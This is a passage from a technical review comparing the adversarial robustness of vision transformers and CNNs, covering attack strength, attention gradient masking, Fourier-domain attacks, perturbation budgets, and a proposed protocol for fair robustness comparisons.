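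Benz and colleagues found that, at 3/255, FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 93.9% of pictures and ViT-L/16 on 67.3%, but 20 steps of PGD fooled both on 100%. The gap also depended on the attack when they measured the perturbation needed to fool each model. A black-box attack that receives only the predicted label needed an average ℓ2 perturbation more than four times as large for ViT-L/16 as for ResNet-50 (7.41 and 1.74), while the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack needed 0.46 and 0.37. Most of the transformer's apparent advantage came from small perturbations being harder to find, although the black-box test used only 100 pictures.

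Tang and colleagues found that ViTs were less robust than ResNets under FGSM, a weak attack, but more robust under AutoAttack, a much stronger one. Weak attacks don't always favour transformers, so there is no simple correction for old FGSM results.

Jain and Dutta, in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2024), trace part of the problem to gradient masking inside the self-attention blocks. Each block turns scores s into weights α with a softmax, and the effect of a score on a weight is

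$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{ij}}{\partial s_{ik}}=\alpha_{ij}\big(\mathbf 1[j=k]-\alpha_{ik}\big)$$

If the highest score for a token exceeds the next by 10, the second weight is about 0.00005 and the gradient is small but usable. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a lead of more than about 104 makes every other weight exactly zero, along with all the derivatives in the formula. The attack can still follow gradients through the value vectors, but it has no gradient for redirecting the weights. Jain and Dutta plotted these leads for a normally trained ViT-B/16, and the plot for the last block extends to about 1,000.

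To reduce masking, they multiply the scores by a factor below one while computing the attack. A factor of 0.01 shrinks a gap of 1,000 between scores to 10. On CIFAR-10, this factor lowered an adversarially trained ViT-B/16's accuracy under 100-step PGD from 61.1% to 59.4%. Using a separate factor for each block, found by searching for those that change the internal representations most, lowered accuracy to 58.0%. A factor of 10, which should make masking worse, raised accuracy to 66.8%.

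These results fit the explanation, but part of the drop may have another cause. Clean accuracy also changes slightly with the factor, which suggests that Jain and Dutta tested the perturbed images on the altered network instead of the original one. The altered network might be slightly less robust. If the correction is genuine, three points is enough to matter in a close comparison such as Bai's. AutoAttack partly guards against this problem because one of its four attacks needs no gradients.

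Patch-Fool, the attack used in the detector tests described earlier, is designed for ViTs. It selects the patch that the other tokens draw on most and changes its pixels to raise both the classification loss and the self-attention weight on that patch. Gu and colleagues' single-patch attack, which is of the same general kind, fooled DeiT-small about twice as often as ResNet-50.

Bai and colleagues got the opposite order with another patch attack. Their attack covered up to 10% of the image with patches from a dictionary of textures and did not target self-attention. Under this attack, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. ResNet-50 reached 52.4% after they trained it with two of DeiT's augmentation methods, one of which pastes part of one image into another. Either family can therefore be more robust to patches, depending on the attack method and the training images.

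### Pixels, phases and the size of a fair attack

Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, asked whether ordinary attacks are biased against CNNs. They used the Fourier transform, which describes a picture X as waves with magnitudes M and phases φ. The magnitude is the strength of a wave and the phase is its position, so changing a phase moves light and dark bands sideways. Their attack can change magnitudes, phases or pixels:

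$$X'=\mathcal F^{-1}\big\{(M\otimes\delta_{\text{mag}})\,e^{i(\phi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\big\}+\delta_{\text{pixel}}$$

Here ⊗ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The attack keeps magnitudes and pixel values within their valid ranges, and in each test it optimises only one of the three perturbations. It minimises an adjustable constant times the ℓ2 difference between the original and attacked images, minus the classification loss. Changing the constant gives attacks of different strengths, which Kim and colleagues compare by PSNR.

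Of the pixel, magnitude and phase attacks, the pixel attack was the strongest on ResNets and the phase attack was the strongest on ViTs and Swin-B. Where success rates were high, transformers were at least as robust as ResNets to the pixel attack but more vulnerable to the magnitude and phase attacks. But at PSNRs above about 45 to 50 dB, which correspond to changes of roughly 1.4 to 0.8 grey levels per entry, ViTs and DeiT-S became about as robust as the ResNets to the magnitude and phase attacks, and the ResNets were more vulnerable than every transformer to the pixel attack.

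An unrestricted pixel perturbation can produce any image that a phase perturbation can, at the same PSNR. If the phase attack succeeds more often on a ViT, the pixel attack must have missed perturbations that would have worked. A fair comparison would use the strongest attack on each network, which is the pixel attack for the ResNets and the phase attack for the ViTs.

ResNet-50 has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Restricting the phase attack to high frequencies made it more effective, even though the unrestricted version could have found the same perturbations. Limiting the search to a well-chosen set of directions evidently helps, and the best set differs between CNNs and vision transformers.

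Training also affects which attack is most effective. DeiT-S, which was trained with a CNN teacher, was most vulnerable to the pixel attack, like the ResNets. A version trained without the teacher was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like the other transformers. Architecture alone therefore does not determine which frequencies a network relies on.

### When the same budget is not the same test

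The same perturbation budget can change the image by different amounts when the perturbation is added after normalisation. A budget of 4/255 is then 0.9 grey levels for a network that divides pixel values by 0.229 and 2 grey levels for one that divides by 0.5.

Image resolution also matters. One of Aldahdooh's hybrids takes images 384 pixels wide, so its input has 2.9 times as many values as a 224-pixel-wide image. By the square-root rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the same ℓ∞ budget would have about 1.7 times the effect, though their proof doesn't cover transformers. Aldahdooh and colleagues excluded this network from some comparisons because of its larger input. In Tang's benchmark, larger EfficientNets, which are CNNs that also take larger images, were less robust under ℓ∞ attacks.

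Even matching two networks by size is ambiguous. Pinto and colleagues point out that ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 have almost the same number of weights, about 305 million, but ViT-L/16 needs four times as much computation per image because it uses smaller patches.

### Orders that change with budget and norm

Benz and colleagues ran PGD attacks with perturbation sizes from 0.1 to 3 grey levels. They report a success rate, which is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies, including those it misclassified before the attack. The table shows these rates converted to accuracy for ResNet-50 and for a ViT-L/16 trained only on the standard ImageNet images.

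| Budget in grey levels | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.2% | 93.0% |
| 0.1 | 55.1% | 64.2% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| 0.5 | 9.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% |

The curves cross between 0.1 and 0.3 grey levels. At 0.1, the ViT is less accurate than the ResNet, but most of that gap was there before the attack, which removed 30% of the ViT's correct answers and 31% of the ResNet's. Benz and colleagues describe results like this as reduced robustness of the transformers at very small perturbations. After allowing for clean accuracy, however, the ViT has no real disadvantage at 0.1 and a clear advantage at 0.3.

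Tang and colleagues found that the ranking reversed in the other direction. Under PGD attacks, DeiTs were more robust than ResNeXts (a variant of ResNet) at a perturbation size of 0.5/255 and less robust at 2/255. An 8-bit image file can store only part of this range, because its pixel values change in steps of 1/255. The ranking also changes in Shao's certified results. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, T2T-ViT-14 has a certified accuracy of 40.4%, compared with 45.8% for ResNet-50, but at 0.5 it leads by 30.4% to 26.8%.

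The effect of pretraining on more images also depends on perturbation size. Under Kim's pixel, magnitude and phase attacks, a ViT-B pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection was more robust than one without this pretraining when the PSNR was below 45 dB. At higher PSNRs, where perturbations are smaller, it was more vulnerable, especially to the pixel attack. Shao and colleagues mostly used very small perturbations, which may help explain why they found no benefit from pretraining.

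Changing the norm can also reverse the order. Under ℓ∞, the ViT-L/16 in the table is ahead of ResNet-50 at 0.3 grey levels and above. Under ℓ2, however, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a smaller average perturbation for the ViT (0.335) than for the ResNet (0.371). Clean errors may again contribute to the difference, if the averages count images that were misclassified before the attack as zero.

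Aldahdooh's results vary across norms in a less regular way. Hybrids did best under ℓ2 PGD at a budget of 2, ViT-L/16 and two hybrids under ℓ1 PGD at 400, and ViT-S/16 under ℓ∞ PGD at 1/255. Each PGD attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. When an ℓ∞ attack starts from the original image, a pixel value reaches the limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction, so a weak attack may explain part of the irregularity. In Tang's benchmark, larger EfficientNets were more robust than smaller ones under ℓ1 and ℓ2 PGD but less robust under ℓ∞.

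### Where the ranking stands

With standard training, plain ViTs are usually more robust than older CNNs such as ResNets at ℓ∞ budgets below about one grey level. This advantage shrinks when training is matched, and it can reverse under a different norm or an attack better suited to ViTs. With adversarial training, the most closely matched CNN and ViT are equally robust at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

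These comparisons are all several years old, and none includes state-space models, a newer family that processes patches in sequence and updates a running summary instead of comparing every pair of tokens. No 2025 or 2026 study appears to have trained a modern CNN, a ViT, a hybrid and a state-space model with equally well-tuned recipes and then tested all four across a range of perturbation sizes.

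Current leaderboards, such as RobustBench and the tests by Scionis and colleagues, rank finished classifiers whose makers chose their own data, network size and training method. These rankings help users choose a classifier, but they don't isolate the effect of architecture, which may have had little to do with the winner's place.

### A protocol for a fair sweep

A comparison that avoids the failures above would need the following steps:

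1. Tune each architecture's training separately, with the same amount of effort and the same data, and train several copies of each. An identical recipe handicapped Tang's ViT-B/16, while different recipes moved DeiT-S by 21 points.
2. Specify the perturbation in grey levels on the original picture, before normalisation, and give all networks the same resolution. Otherwise, one network may receive a larger perturbation at the same nominal budget.
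3. Choose budgets that cover the fall of every curve. Bai's standard networks were still apart at 0.001 and both at 0% at 4/255, with nothing measured in between. Label any budget too small to survive rounding, and for adversarially trained networks include budgets on both sides of the training budget.
4. Attack every network with a pool that includes AutoAttack, a minimum-norm attack, a version with rescaled self-attention scores for transformers, and searches over phases and frequencies. Check every perturbation on the original network and keep the smallest successful one for each picture. PGD alone put Swin-S ahead of a ResNet that beats it under AutoAttack.
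5. Double the number of steps at the largest budgets until the results stop changing. ViT-L/16 seemed to withstand a third of the attacks at 3/255 under FGSM and withstood none under PGD.
6. Use the same pictures for all networks, and report accuracy both on all pictures and on those that every network labels correctly. Clean errors alone put Benz's ViT-L/16 behind at 0.1 grey levels.
7. Repeat the sweep under ℓ2 and, if patches matter for the application, with patches of several sizes aligned with the ViT's grid. The order of the two families changed between ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and between two kinds of patch attack.
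8. Before crediting self-attention or any other component, change that component alone and retrain. Replacing ReLU with GELU removed a gap of 9 points that looked like an advantage of transformers.
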